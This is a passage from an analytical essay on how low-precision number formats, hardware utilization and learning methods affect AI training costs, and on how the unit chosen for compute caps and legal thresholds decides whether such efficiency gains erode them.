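At three points during Ultra's training run, NVIDIA copied the model, switched the copy to BF16, and trained it for another 74 billion tokens. On average, the NVFP4 model's loss was less than 0.4% above that of the copies. This is an indirect test, since NVIDIA didn't train a second Ultra entirely in BF16, and each copy had already been trained on trillions of tokens in NVFP4. NVIDIA's earlier work suggests that switching to BF16 removes most of the gap in loss but not always all of it, so the gap to a model trained in BF16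 from the start might be somewhat larger.

*Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a smaller model trained in NVFP4 for about 4.5 trillion tokens and then in BF16. OpenAI is also rumoured to have used FP4 to train GPT-OSS-120B, but *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* notes that no public documentation confirms this.

| Source | Parameters | Tokens | Compared with | Extra loss in FP4 |
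|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | FP8 | Just over 1.5% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | Under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion, 3 billion active | 1 trillion | BF16 | Just over 0.8% |
| Hu | 8 billion | 160 billion | BF16 | 0.87% to 6.53% |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion, 55 billion active | 20 trillion | Copies switched to BF16 | Under 0.4% |

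### Why coarser numbers can act like a smaller model

A parameter with fewer bits can take fewer values, so a model made of such parameters can represent fewer functions. In this respect it resembles a model with fewer parameters. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, turned this idea into a formula. They started from the usual scaling law and replaced the number of parameters, N, with an effective number that depends on the number of bits, P:

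N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

L = E + A / N_eff^α + B / D^β

Here γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The term is cubed because they rounded the weights, the activations and the part of attention that stores earlier tokens, and each contributes one factor. They also assumed that an operation with half as many bits takes half as much compute.

With γ = 4, an illustrative value, the formula gives:

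| Bits | Effective share of parameters | Cost per parameter | Effective parameters for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 1 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 65% | 0.5 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.25 | 1.01 |

Of 4, 8 and 16 bits, 8 is the best choice. Training at 16 bits uses more compute for precision that hardly helps, while at 4 bits the model's effective parameter count falls about as fast as the compute needed per parameter. Kumar and colleagues' own fit put the best precision at 7 to 8 bits, whatever the compute budget. They warned that going below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large to compensate.

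The numbers in "Scaling Laws for Precision" come from 465 training runs, with models of up to 1.7 billion parameters and up to 26 billion tokens. Most runs rounded to integer formats, and only in the forward pass. The paper describes its findings as suggestive and says changes in model design would probably close much of the gap with full-precision training. Training in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, has since worked far better than the formula suggests. The numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but the idea of an effective parameter count has lasted longer.

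*Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026) builds on a scaling law called Quartet, in which rounding in the forward pass acts like shrinking the model and rounding in the backward pass acts like reducing the training data. Rounding in the forward pass seems to matter more. In a 430-million-parameter model, using NVFP4 only in the forward pass raised loss by 0.9% to 1.2%, compared with 0.3% to 0.7% when it was used only in the backward pass.

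In both older laws, a developer can always make up for rounding with a bigger model or more data. Kim and colleagues argue that some of the error never goes away, and add a fixed amount for each pass:

L = (A / (ρ_N × N)^α + B / (ρ_D × D)^β)^γ + ε_f + ε_b + E

ρ_N and ρ_D are the effective shares of the parameters and the data, and ε_f and ε_b are the lasting errors from the forward and backward passes. (The γ here is a fitted exponent, unrelated to the one in the earlier formula.)

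A model with one weight shows how rounding can cause a lasting error. The best value for the weight is 0.25, the loss is the squared distance from that value, and the format can store only whole numbers. The software also keeps a precise copy of the weight, which starts at 0.5 and rounds up to 1. The gradient at 1 moves the copy down, so it then rounds to 0. The gradient at 0 moves it back up by only a third as much per step, so it takes three steps to return to 0.5. The rounded weight therefore repeats 1, 0, 0, 0 however long training continues. Its average loss is 3/16, compared with 1/16 if it stayed at 0.

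If errors like this persist in real models, low precision becomes less worthwhile as training compute grows, because the loss from limited model size and limited data shrinks while the error from low precision remains. Suppose NVFP4 runs three times as fast as BF16, and FP8 runs 1.8 times as fast. Under Kim and colleagues' law, FP8 is then the best choice for the forward pass above about 10²⁰ operations, and for both the forward and backward passes above about 5 × 10²². NVIDIA used more than a hundred times that many operations to train Nemotron 3 Ultra, mostly in NVFP4.

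That doesn't refute the law, since nobody knows how an FP8 version of Ultra would have turned out. But the law is based on models with at most 0.9 billion parameters, and the largest of those runs took about 2 × 10²⁰ operations. Theory is also inconclusive. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026), a mathematical analysis of training with stochastic rounding, finds that low precision need not impose a minimum error if the model and the length of training grow together. But it also finds that the error falls more slowly with added computation, by an amount that depends on where in the calculation the rounding happens.

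Developers can also avoid a lasting error by switching from FP4 to a higher precision late in training. NVIDIA switched its 12-billion-parameter model to BF16 after 8.2 trillion of its 10 trillion tokens, and the final loss matched that of the FP8 baseline. Switching only the forward pass cut the gap in loss from 1.5% to 0.5%, with 6% of all the computation in higher precision.

### When rounding breaks training

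Besides the failures in FP4, low-precision training has failed in BF16, the standard choice, in code that was supposed to compute the same function as before.

For more than two years, people training GPT-2 with FlashAttention in BF16 reported that the loss would suddenly explode after several thousand steps. They could prevent this by going back to ordinary attention or 32-bit numbers, but they didn't know why it happened. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* traces the explosion to two things that reinforced each other. Rounding errors in BF16 were biased in one direction instead of cancelling out, and the model's internal representations became so similar that the errors kept pushing the weights the same way. The bias matters because a thousand errors of 0.001 add up to 1 if they all have the same sign, but typically to only about 0.03 if their signs are random.

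*Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026) identifies a different failure in FlashAttention-3, which appears late in training without obvious warning. It occurs because rounding to BF16 in the backward pass breaks a conservation law that the exact gradient satisfies. No repair to the forward pass can remove the error. A correction that restores the law returns the final loss to the level of 32-bit attention, with 4.7% overhead.

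*Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes a training failure that began when NVIDIA's engineers switched from FP32 to BF16 for summing the output layer's gradients. They wanted to save time by sending less data between chips. Ultra learns to predict several tokens ahead as well as the next one, and the extra predictions contribute little to those gradients. In BF16, adding a number less than about a 500th the size of the running total has no effect, so most of that contribution disappeared. The loss diverged after about 8 trillion tokens. Training recovered after the engineers went back to an earlier copy of the model and returned to FP32 sums.

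FP4 didn't cause the second divergence, at around 16 trillion tokens, since switching the whole model to BF16 didn't stop it. NVIDIA stopped it by lowering the learning rate earlier, and shortened the planned run to 20 trillion tokens, but never found the cause.

### Reinforcement learning with two sets of numbers

After pretraining, developers often improve a model with reinforcement learning. The model generates many answers, software scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Developers usually run the model in one program to generate the answers and in another to compute the updates, each with its own kernels and often its own number format. Even with the same parameters, the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

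The usual update rule assumes that the model being trained wrote the answers. If rounding makes that slightly false, the software can correct for it by weighting each update by a ratio:

r = probability in the training program / probability in the writing program

Small differences can compound, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the ratio were 1.001 for every token, it would be about 148 for a 5,000-token answer. In practice, many of the differences cancel, but a few answers can still have huge ratios and dominate an update. Leaving the ratios out of the calculation biases the updates and can make training unstable.

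Truncated importance sampling is a compromise that uses the ratio but caps it. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that a model trained in NVFP4, with answers generated in FP8 and this correction, came within 2% of the performance of one that used BF16 throughout. This suggests that the problem is manageable, but doesn't show how much of the remaining gap comes from the mismatch and how much from the coarser training arithmetic.

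A faster kernel in the program that writes the answers can also cause a mismatch, because even a function-preserving kernel can change the probabilities slightly. Such a change would normally be harmless in pretraining, where the training text doesn't depend on the model. But in reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training data, so the change can affect what it learns.

### How far "same learning, lower cost" holds

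With a good training recipe, a network learns approximately the same thing at lower precision. Developers trust FP8 enough that NVIDIA used it as the standard for judging FP4. In the larger FP4 experiments, the loss is usually 0.3% to 1.5% higher than at higher precision, and ability tests rarely show a difference.

Closing a 1% gap in loss can take a lot of computation. In one of NVIDIA's experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, loss was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 than with BF16, and about 2.5% higher with MXFP4 than with BF16. The MXFP4 model had to train on 36% more tokens to match the NVFP4 model's loss. F, the number of operations needed to reach a given loss, was therefore 36% higher with MXFP4 than with NVFP4.

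Whether a format saves money depends on both its speed and its effect on F. Suppose a 4-bit format needs 36% more operations than BF16 to reach the same loss. If operations run twice as fast, the run costs 1.36 / 2 = 0.68 times as much as in BF16, a saving of about a third. *Dory1.0-4B* reports a speed-up of only about 20% over BF16, because much of the work stayed in higher precision. With that speed-up, the run would cost 1.36 / 1.2 = 1.13 times as much. The extra operations would also use up more of a training cap if the cap counts a 4-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one.

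Lower precision by itself therefore doesn't count as algorithmic progress in the narrow sense. It makes each operation cheaper, but generally leaves F about the same or raises it a little. Research on low-precision recipes is harder to classify. Agrusa and colleagues lowered the loss that a model reaches in FP4 with the same number of operations, so they reduced F compared with earlier FP4 recipes, but F is still higher than with BF16. A definition of restricted research based on whether someone has reduced F would have to specify whether the baseline is earlier FP4 recipes or BF16.

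## How large the gains from systems engineering have been

Estimates of the savings from systems engineering range from almost nothing to a factor of about 20. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline, since the same fast program is a much larger improvement over careless code than over good code.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest, begun in May 2024, to train a small language model as fast as possible. The main track starts from GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. Contestants use eight H100s and must reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. They may change the model's design, the optimizer or the low-level code. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

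The chips and the target loss stay the same, so the speed-up is a cost-efficiency gain without any hardware progress. Dividing it by the fall in operations leaves the part that came from utilization and number formats. Hans Gundlach, the first author of the 2025 study that compared transformers with LSTMs, made this calculation in 2026. He had two AI systems, Claude and Codex, estimate the training tokens and operations behind each record. He also had Claude assign each record to one category, such as architecture or optimizer, and spot-checked the results.

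Gundlach found that improvements other than reducing the number of operations contributed a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole contest. Performing fewer operations contributed the remaining factor of about 28. Changes to the architecture contributed more than any other category, though the categories are rough because many records combined several changes. The factor of 1.1 depends on the estimated operation counts rather than on these categories, and a 20% error in the count for the first or last record could erase the gain or triple it.

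Some individual records are hard to reconcile with a total of only 1.1. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that one contestant gained 9% just by installing a newer version of PyTorch, the programming library the contest uses. That accounts for nearly all of the 1.1, yet other contestants also merged kernels and improved memory access. If the operation counts are right, some changes must have lowered utilization, as a new model design can when it needs fewer operations but runs them less efficiently. The 1.1 is therefore a net figure, and the kernel work alone may have produced a larger gain.

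The contest also started from fast code, Andrej Karpathy's 2024 program llm.c, which already used FlashAttention and fused kernels. If this baseline had taken four times as long to perform the same operations, the final program's systems gain would have been 4.4. Contestants also use only eight chips in one machine, so they never have to coordinate thousands of chips, which is where much of the time in large runs is lost. In the contest's track for a 350-million-parameter model, Gundlach found a wider gap between the reduction in time and the reduction in operations, though the reduction in operations still explained most of the speed-up.

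### Reproducing GPT-2

To look further back, Gundlach compared OpenAI's training of the full-size GPT-2 in 2019 with a reproduction by Karpathy that cost $672 in 2024. He puts the original cost at $43,000 to $50,000. Hardware became about 10 times cheaper per operation in between, by his estimate, and Karpathy needed about a third as many operations, thanks to better data and fewer repeated passes through it. Whatever remains should be the gain from systems engineering:

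50,000 / (10 × 3 × 672) = 2.5

Gundlach instead gives 2.25, which is the result if hardware improved 11-fold. His underlying figures do imply an 11-fold improvement in operations per dollar. In 2019, $8 an hour rented 420 trillion operations per second. In 2024, $3.44 an hour rented an H100, which he rates at 1,979 trillion.

However, an H100 reaches 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second only when half the entries in one of the matrices are zeros that it can skip. Its peak for ordinary 16-bit multiplication is 989 trillion. By that figure, hardware improved about 5.5-fold, and the gain left for systems engineering rises to 4.5-fold, or 3.9-fold if GPT-2 cost $43,000.

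The same data allow a rough estimate of utilization. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters. If OpenAI trained it on 100 billion tokens, as Karpathy believes, the run took about 9 × 10²⁰ operations and used about 11% of the hardware's peak. Karpathy's run used about 30 billion tokens and reached about 39%. The 11% estimate is uncertain because OpenAI never published how many passes it made through its data. Gundlach assumes 10 and thinks the true number could be three times higher or lower. With 30 passes, utilization in 2019 would have been 33%, only slightly below that of Karpathy's run.

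Parker Whitfill, who has also studied the speedrun, estimates that GPT-2 training became 707 times faster on fixed hardware. He and Gundlach both find that the operations needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year. That is a factor of 27 to 41 over seven years, which would leave a factor of 17 to 26 for systems engineering. Whitfill's total includes the switch to BF16, because a faster number format counts as better software when the hardware is fixed. Gundlach's calculation for GPT-2 includes the switch in the chip's peak rate and so counts it as hardware. Nobody could have trained GPT-2 on an H100 in 2019, so Whitfill's larger figure measures how inefficiently old code would use a new chip, not what anyone actually saved.

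### Utilization since GPT-3

In an early version of his essay, Steven Byrnes guessed that systems engineering had made training up to 20 times as efficient. A commenter replied that the right figure was about 2, and listed the utilization of published runs. (The commenter said that Claude had written most of the reply, with many corrections.) The first entry is Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training software, which reached 30% of peak on a single V100 in 2019. The table below combines the rest of the list with GPT-3 and two runs from 2026. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 10,000 V100s for 14.8 days and performed 3.14 × 10²³ operations, or about 20% of what the chips could have done at peak.

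| Run | Year | Chips | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 10,000 V100s | About 20% |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 6,000 TPU v4s | 46% |
| MegaScale (ByteDance) | 2024 | 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 16,000 H100s | 38–43% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 2025 | 32,000 H100s | 39% of the 16-bit peak |
| EngGPT2 | 2026 | Not compared | About 21% |
| Beam | 2026 | B300s | 21% |

Utilization rose after GPT-3 but has shown no steady trend since. The two 2026 runs are from smaller developers, and the leading companies no longer publish utilization figures, so the table can't show whether the best runs have improved. Meta trained Llama 4 with 8-bit numbers, which could have doubled the speed, but each chip did about as much useful work per second as in the 16-bit run for Llama 3.1. Llama 4 used twice as many chips and a mixture-of-experts design, both of which add communication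 between chips.

Meanwhile the chips became much faster. A V100 has a 16-bit peak of 125 trillion operations per second, and at about 20% utilization each of GPT-3's chips did about 25 trillion useful operations per second. An H100 at 40% utilization does about 400 trillion, which is 16 times as many. The higher peak rate accounts for a factor of 8 and the higher utilization for a factor of 2.

This calculation attributes none of the factor of 8 to engineers, but they had to rewrite a lot of software to get it. FlashAttention-2 reached up to 73% of peak on the A100 but only 35% on the H100. The H100's peak is 3.2 times as high, but attention would have run only 1.5 times as fast as on the A100 with the old kernel. FlashAttention-3 reached 75% on the H100, which made attention 3.3 times as fast as on the A100. Comparing only 73% with 75% would suggest almost no progress in software.

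Byrnes accepted this point when he revised the essay. He now thinks that on a fixed set of chips, engineers could gain a factor of 20 over a sufficiently "slapdash implementation", and perhaps 3 over code that others have already spent months improving. Measured from year to year, the gain would look close to zero, because chips and models change and engineers have to keep optimizing just to maintain the same efficiency.

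Another commenter doubted that even a factor of 10 was plausible, because FlashAttention speeds up only the attention step, and most of a transformer's work is large matrix multiplications that already run efficiently. If attention takes 30% of the time and a new kernel makes it three times as fast, the whole run takes 80% as long, a speed-up of 1.25. A factor of 20 requires a baseline that is inefficient at almost every step.

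Large runs use about twice as much of each chip's peak performance as GPT-3 did. The factor of 20 is how much slower careless code could still be than good code on the same chip, but no company spending millions on a run would use careless code. Neither number measures how far utilization would have fallen if engineers had stopped work in 2020, which may be the most useful thing to know about a research ban.

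### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

People often cite DeepSeek-V3 as proof of how much clever engineering can save. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, compares its 2.788 million GPU-hours with the 30.84 million for Llama 3.1 405B, and credits DeepSeek's attention design, its mixture-of-experts architecture and its mixed-precision training. The first two change the model, while the third makes the arithmetic cheaper. An estimate of the operations in each run separates the two kinds of saving:

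| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama ÷ DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
| Operations (6 × N × D) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11.5 |
| GPU-hours | 2.788 million (H800) | 30.84 million (H100) | 11.1 |
| Useful operations per chip per second | 327 trillion | 341 trillion | 1.04 |

Llama took 11 times as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek-V3 because it took 11.5 times as many operations. Nearly all of that difference comes from active parameters, since DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. If we treat the two models as equally capable, DeepSeek-V3's advantage comes almost entirely from needing fewer operations. Sanderson and colleagues based their upper estimate of 11 for mixture-of-experts models on GPU-hours, but counting operations instead would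 barely change it.

DeepSeek's chips did slightly less useful work per second than Meta's, even though DeepSeek did most of its multiplications in FP8 and Meta used BF16. But DeepSeek had a harder job because it used H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. The H800 has the same peak rate for these formats but slower links between chips, and those links had to carry the traffic to and from the experts.

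DeepSeek reported that communication between chips would take about as long as computation, so it designed a pipeline schedule in which a chip computes with one micro-batch while it exchanges data for another. Without any overlap, the run might have taken up to twice as long, or 5.6 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek's advantage over Llama would then have been 5.5-fold instead of 11-fold. FP8 also helped by speeding up the multiplications and reducing the memory they needed, but DeepSeek didn't publish a full BF16 run, so nobody outside the company can say how many hours FP8 saved.

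V3's systems engineering helped lower the cost of its training operations, but didn't reduce the number it needed. A developer who trained the same model with poor software would have saved just as many operations, but perhaps only half as much money.

### How much is left to save

A developer who trains in BF16 at 40% utilization could in theory cut the cost of the run by a factor of 2.5 by reaching 100% utilization. On hardware that runs FP4 four times as fast as BF16, switching formats could save another factor of 4, for a total of 10, if the model learned as much from each token. In practice, an H100 can probably sustain only about 80% of its peak, and the fastest FP4 recipe in Hu's comparison ran about twice as fast as BF16. A more realistic limit is therefore a factor of about 4, with 2 from utilization and 2 from FP4.

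Smaller number formats can't keep producing gains for long. Going from 16 bits to 1 takes only four halvings, and FP4 already uses two of them, with some loss of accuracy. Byrnes argues that these limits rule out steady exponential growth, where a tenfold gain after two years becomes a hundredfold gain after four. In an older interactive model, Epoch AI assumed that parallelism, number formats and similar techniques improved efficiency about 1.35-fold a year, which compounds to about 20-fold over ten years. A training run that started at GPT-3's 20% utilization could gain at most a factor of 5 from better utilization, and would have to halve the size of its number format twice to gain the remaining factor of 4.

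A new chip raises the peak rate and often lowers utilization at first, which gives engineers more room for improvement. But the chip's peak rate limits how much they can gain. Fast matrix multiplication is a possible exception because it could push utilization above 100% under the 6 × N × D rule, though it has had little practical effect so far.

Learning methods have no known limit of this kind. Training must take some minimum number of operations, but nobody knows how many. Gundlach thinks the number needed could fall by several more orders of magnitude. If it fell threefold each year, the gain from learning methods would match the theoretical factor of 10 in about two years and reach a factor of 100 in about four.

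The evidence so far also suggests that learning methods have produced larger gains than systems engineering. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined each year's public training recipe with each year's public data, for 2019 to 2025, and trained small models using up to 10¹⁹ operations. At that scale, better data reduced the operations needed by a factor of 12, and better models by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the combined reduction is a factor of about 44, roughly ten times the corrected GPT-2 estimate for systems engineering over a similar period. They evaluated the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, and the gain from data might be smaller if measured by loss.

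### Runs that would otherwise be impossible

Gundlach argues that much of the work on kernels and parallelism makes larger models possible and does less to reduce the cost of existing ones, which would explain why companies seem to put so much effort into it if the savings are limited. For example, training usually stores four 32-bit numbers for each parameter: the parameter itself, its gradient and two records for the optimizer. For 405 billion parameters, these take up about 6.5 trillion bytes, which would fill the memory of 81 H100s before training processed any text. The run would be impossible without a way to split up the model, so there is no old cost to compare with the new one, and the cost-efficiency gain is undefined.

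Systems engineering also determines how much useful computation a company gets from buying more chips. Going from 1,000 chips to 100,000 gives 100 times as much if utilization stays at 40%, but only 10 times as much if it drops to 4%. Utilization can't exceed 100%, but the contribution from keeping it steady can still be large because it grows with the size of the cluster. An estimate of efficiency would show no change, since utilization stayed the same, and the whole gain would be attributed to the chips.

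Larger runs may in turn lead to better learning methods. Josephson argues that the most valuable past advances, above all the transformer, did little for small models but saved a factor of 10 to 50 or more in large ones. Such methods would be hard to find or test without large runs. His team's experiments used models of only about 165 million parameters, and he acknowledges the researcher Tom Davidson's objection that people might be able to extrapolate from small experiments. If Josephson is right, some of the fall in F depends on earlier work on parallelism, and dividing progress into two factors understates what that work contributed.

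### OpenAI's loss record

Trends in models' pretraining loss might offer another way to measure these gains. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organization METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. By this fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

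The record covers 13 models before any reinforcement learning, all tested on the same held-out code. It therefore separates progress in pretraining from progress in later training. This is useful because GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite coming out almost three years apart (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*), so most of the improvement between them must have come from elsewhere.

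A graph of pretraining loss against time doesn't show how much of the improvement came from systems engineering. In the scaling law that Charles and colleagues fitted to their own models, doubling the operations lowers the loss by about 3%. A company could get the same 3% by buying twice as many chips, doubling utilization, or finding a method that needs half as many operations to reach the same loss, and the graph would look the same in each case.

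In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an explanation that involves several of these at once. gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the research accumulated over that time in a single model around March 2026, with larger runs following as the company caught up on computing power. gw presents this as the hypothesis to beat, not as established fact. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes thinks that gains in "compute efficiency" are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research, but the phrase could mean fewer operations or cheaper ones.

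Part of the change could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. With longer tokens, a model makes fewer but harder predictions, which raises the loss per token even if the model is just as good. It isn't clear whether the figures correct for this. The held-out data set is also small. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out.

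*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December, includes a similar curve for Anthropic's models, whose loss has also fallen. This curve has the same limitation. If the companies also published the number of operations used to train each model, outsiders could check whether loss had fallen faster than larger training runs would explain, and so estimate the progress in learning methods and data. To work out how much systems engineering contributed, they would also need chip-hours, chip types and number formats.

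## How the unit of a training cap decides whether efficiency erodes it

A developer who has reached a training cap can still build a more capable model if an improvement lets her fit more training under the same limit. Better learning methods do this under nearly every kind of cap, but whether kernels, compilers and number formats do depends on what the cap measures.

Suppose a developer's training run is exactly at the cap, using 16-bit numbers at 40% utilization, and she then adopts one of four improvements. New kernels raise utilization to 60%. An 8-bit format doubles the chips' speed and, we assume, doesn't hurt learning. One round of Strassen's fast matrix multiplication saves up to an eighth of the operations. A new learning method halves F, the number of operations needed to reach a given loss. The table shows the largest run with the old methods that she could now match within the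 cap, as a multiple of her original run, so 1 means no gain.

| Unit of the cap | Better utilization | 8-bit format | Strassen's method | Better learning method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations, from a formula | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Operations the chips perform | 1 | 1 | Up to 1.14 | 2 |
| Operations weighted by precision | 1 | 2 | Up to 1.14 | 2 |
| Chip-hours | 1.5 | 2 | Up to 1.14, often 1 | 2 |
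| Cluster capacity, with a deadline | 1.5 | 2 | Up to 1.14, often 1 | 2 |
| Money | 1.5 | 2 | Up to 1.14, often 1 | 2 |
| Energy | Between 1 and 1.5 | About 2 | Up to 1.14, often 1 | 2 |
| Measured capability | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Operations, with and without weights

In their draft agreement, Scher and colleagues limit operations because these are relatively easy to define and measure. Under their counting rule, the size of a run is either its FP16-equivalent operations or its total operations in the format used, whichever is higher. They don't define the equivalence, but their formula for chip capacity weights operations by their number of bits. On that basis, an 8-bit operation is worth half an FP16 operation and a 32-bit operation is worth two:

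| Format of a run with 10²⁴ operations | FP16-equivalent | Total | Size under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| BF16 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| FP8 | 5 × 10²³ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| FP4 | 2.5 × 10²³ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |

The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and a developer can't get around that limit by using fewer than 16 bits. If the rule counted only FP16-equivalents, a developer could perform 4 × 10²⁴ operations in FP4 and stay within the limit. That is more than DeepSeek-V3 took, although Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit slightly below the compute used to train models of that size. Faster kernels and better compilers don't help either, because they shorten a run without reducing the number of operations.

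In fact, a developer with plenty of chips would have a reason to avoid FP4, since it usually raises F a little.

The rule is ambiguous for real training recipes, which mix formats. Suppose a run performs 90% of its operations in FP4 and 10% in FP32. If the regulator adds up the whole run before comparing the two totals, the run counts as 10²⁴. If the regulator takes the higher figure for each operation, the run counts as 1.1 × 10²⁴.

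The draft sets a lower cap, 10²³ operations, on further training of models that already exist when the agreement begins. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Developers have released the weights of many of these models, which nobody can undo, but a limit on further training can still rule out large modifications.

A cap on operations also changes which research is worth paying for, because a company at the cap can get a better model from a better learning method but not from a faster kernel. In *Beyond FLOPs*, the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn object that legal thresholds set in operations may arbitrarily steer developers towards designs that need fewer of them. This is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to halt AI progress, because the cap gives companies a reason to fund the research that makes it obsolete.

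### Counting from a formula or from the hardware

The 6 × N × D rule counts the operations that the model's design requires. Counters on the chips could approximate the number performed, which can differ from the number required by a third or more.

Much of the difference between the operations a model requires and the operations the chips perform comes from recomputing intermediate results to save memory. Recomputing the whole forward pass adds about two operations per parameter per token, so for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, the chips perform 8 × N × D operations instead of 6 × N × D. FlashAttention's extra work in the attention step and the empty rows in some mixture-of-experts models also raise the hardware count, while Strassen's method for multiplying matrices lowers it.

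Systems engineers could erode a cap on performed operations, though not by much. If they found enough memory to stop recomputing activations, the developer could train on a third more tokens under the same cap. Calculating operations with the formula 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, prevents this, but the formula has to fit the model. A new design that sends each token through the same layers four times would perform about four times as many operations as the formula gives.

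Scher and colleagues define the measure as the number of "mathematical operations done", which sounds like a hardware count, but they don't mention recomputation. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, don't require developers to include recomputation, and they count every operation equally whatever its precision. Developers may estimate the total from the model's architecture or from chip time, peak rate and utilization. The estimate should be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgement, and developers have to document their assumptions.

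If a developer measures utilization properly, the two methods agree, because a better kernel raises utilization and shortens the run by offsetting amounts. But if she assumes a standard utilization, such as 50%, a kernel that halves the running time also halves her estimate, so a threshold stated in operations works like one in chip-hours.

One of the Commission's examples suggests that this could matter. The Commission estimates that a language model with 1 billion parameters took 6.5 × 10²³ operations to train, based on 370,000 H100-hours at an assumed 50% utilization. By the 6 × N × D rule, a model of that size would need about 108 trillion training tokens to use that many operations. The Commission gives token counts for some of the other language models on its list, and none of them used more than 36 trillion. Either utilization was far below 50%, or the hours included something besides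 ordinary training.

A count also needs a rule for which computation to include. The Commission generally includes all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, she has to count the computation used to generate all 100. But she can leave out exploratory research, even if it leads to more efficient training techniques, and the training of a larger model from which she distils a smaller one. Distillation therefore lets a developer build a very capable model with a low official count.

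### Thresholds in current laws

Current AI laws set thresholds rather than caps, so developers may exceed them but then have to meet extra requirements, such as assessing and reporting risks. The unit matters here as it does for a cap, because an efficient developer may be able to build a powerful model without reaching the threshold.

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts by default as posing "systemic risk". These rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn write that a developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk if it has similar capabilities.

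California's SB 53 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". Including integer operations closes one possible loophole, since some low-precision methods use integer formats. Each operation counts the same regardless of its precision. The total covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, as the law firm Orrick explains in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, now has the same threshold, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

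| Rule | Operations | Further test | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10²⁴ | None | Prohibited |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Exceptions in both directions | Extra duties |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million for the heaviest duties | Extra duties |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million for the heaviest duties | Extra duties |
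| New York's RAISE Act, before amendment | 10²⁶ | Computing cost over $100 million | Extra duties |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | 10²⁶ | Computing cost over $100 million | Extra duties |

### Money

The last two rows of the table show the effect of adding a dollar threshold. SB 1047 would have covered a new model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. The developer would have calculated the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. The original RAISE Act also combined thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, according to *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* by the law firm A&O Shearman.

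Take a run just over 10²⁶ operations, on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Its cost depends on the software and the rental price:

| Run | Chip-hours | Cost at $2.00 an hour | Cost at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers, 40% utilization | 69 million | $139 million | $190 million |
| 16-bit numbers, 60% utilization | 46 million | $93 million | $127 million |
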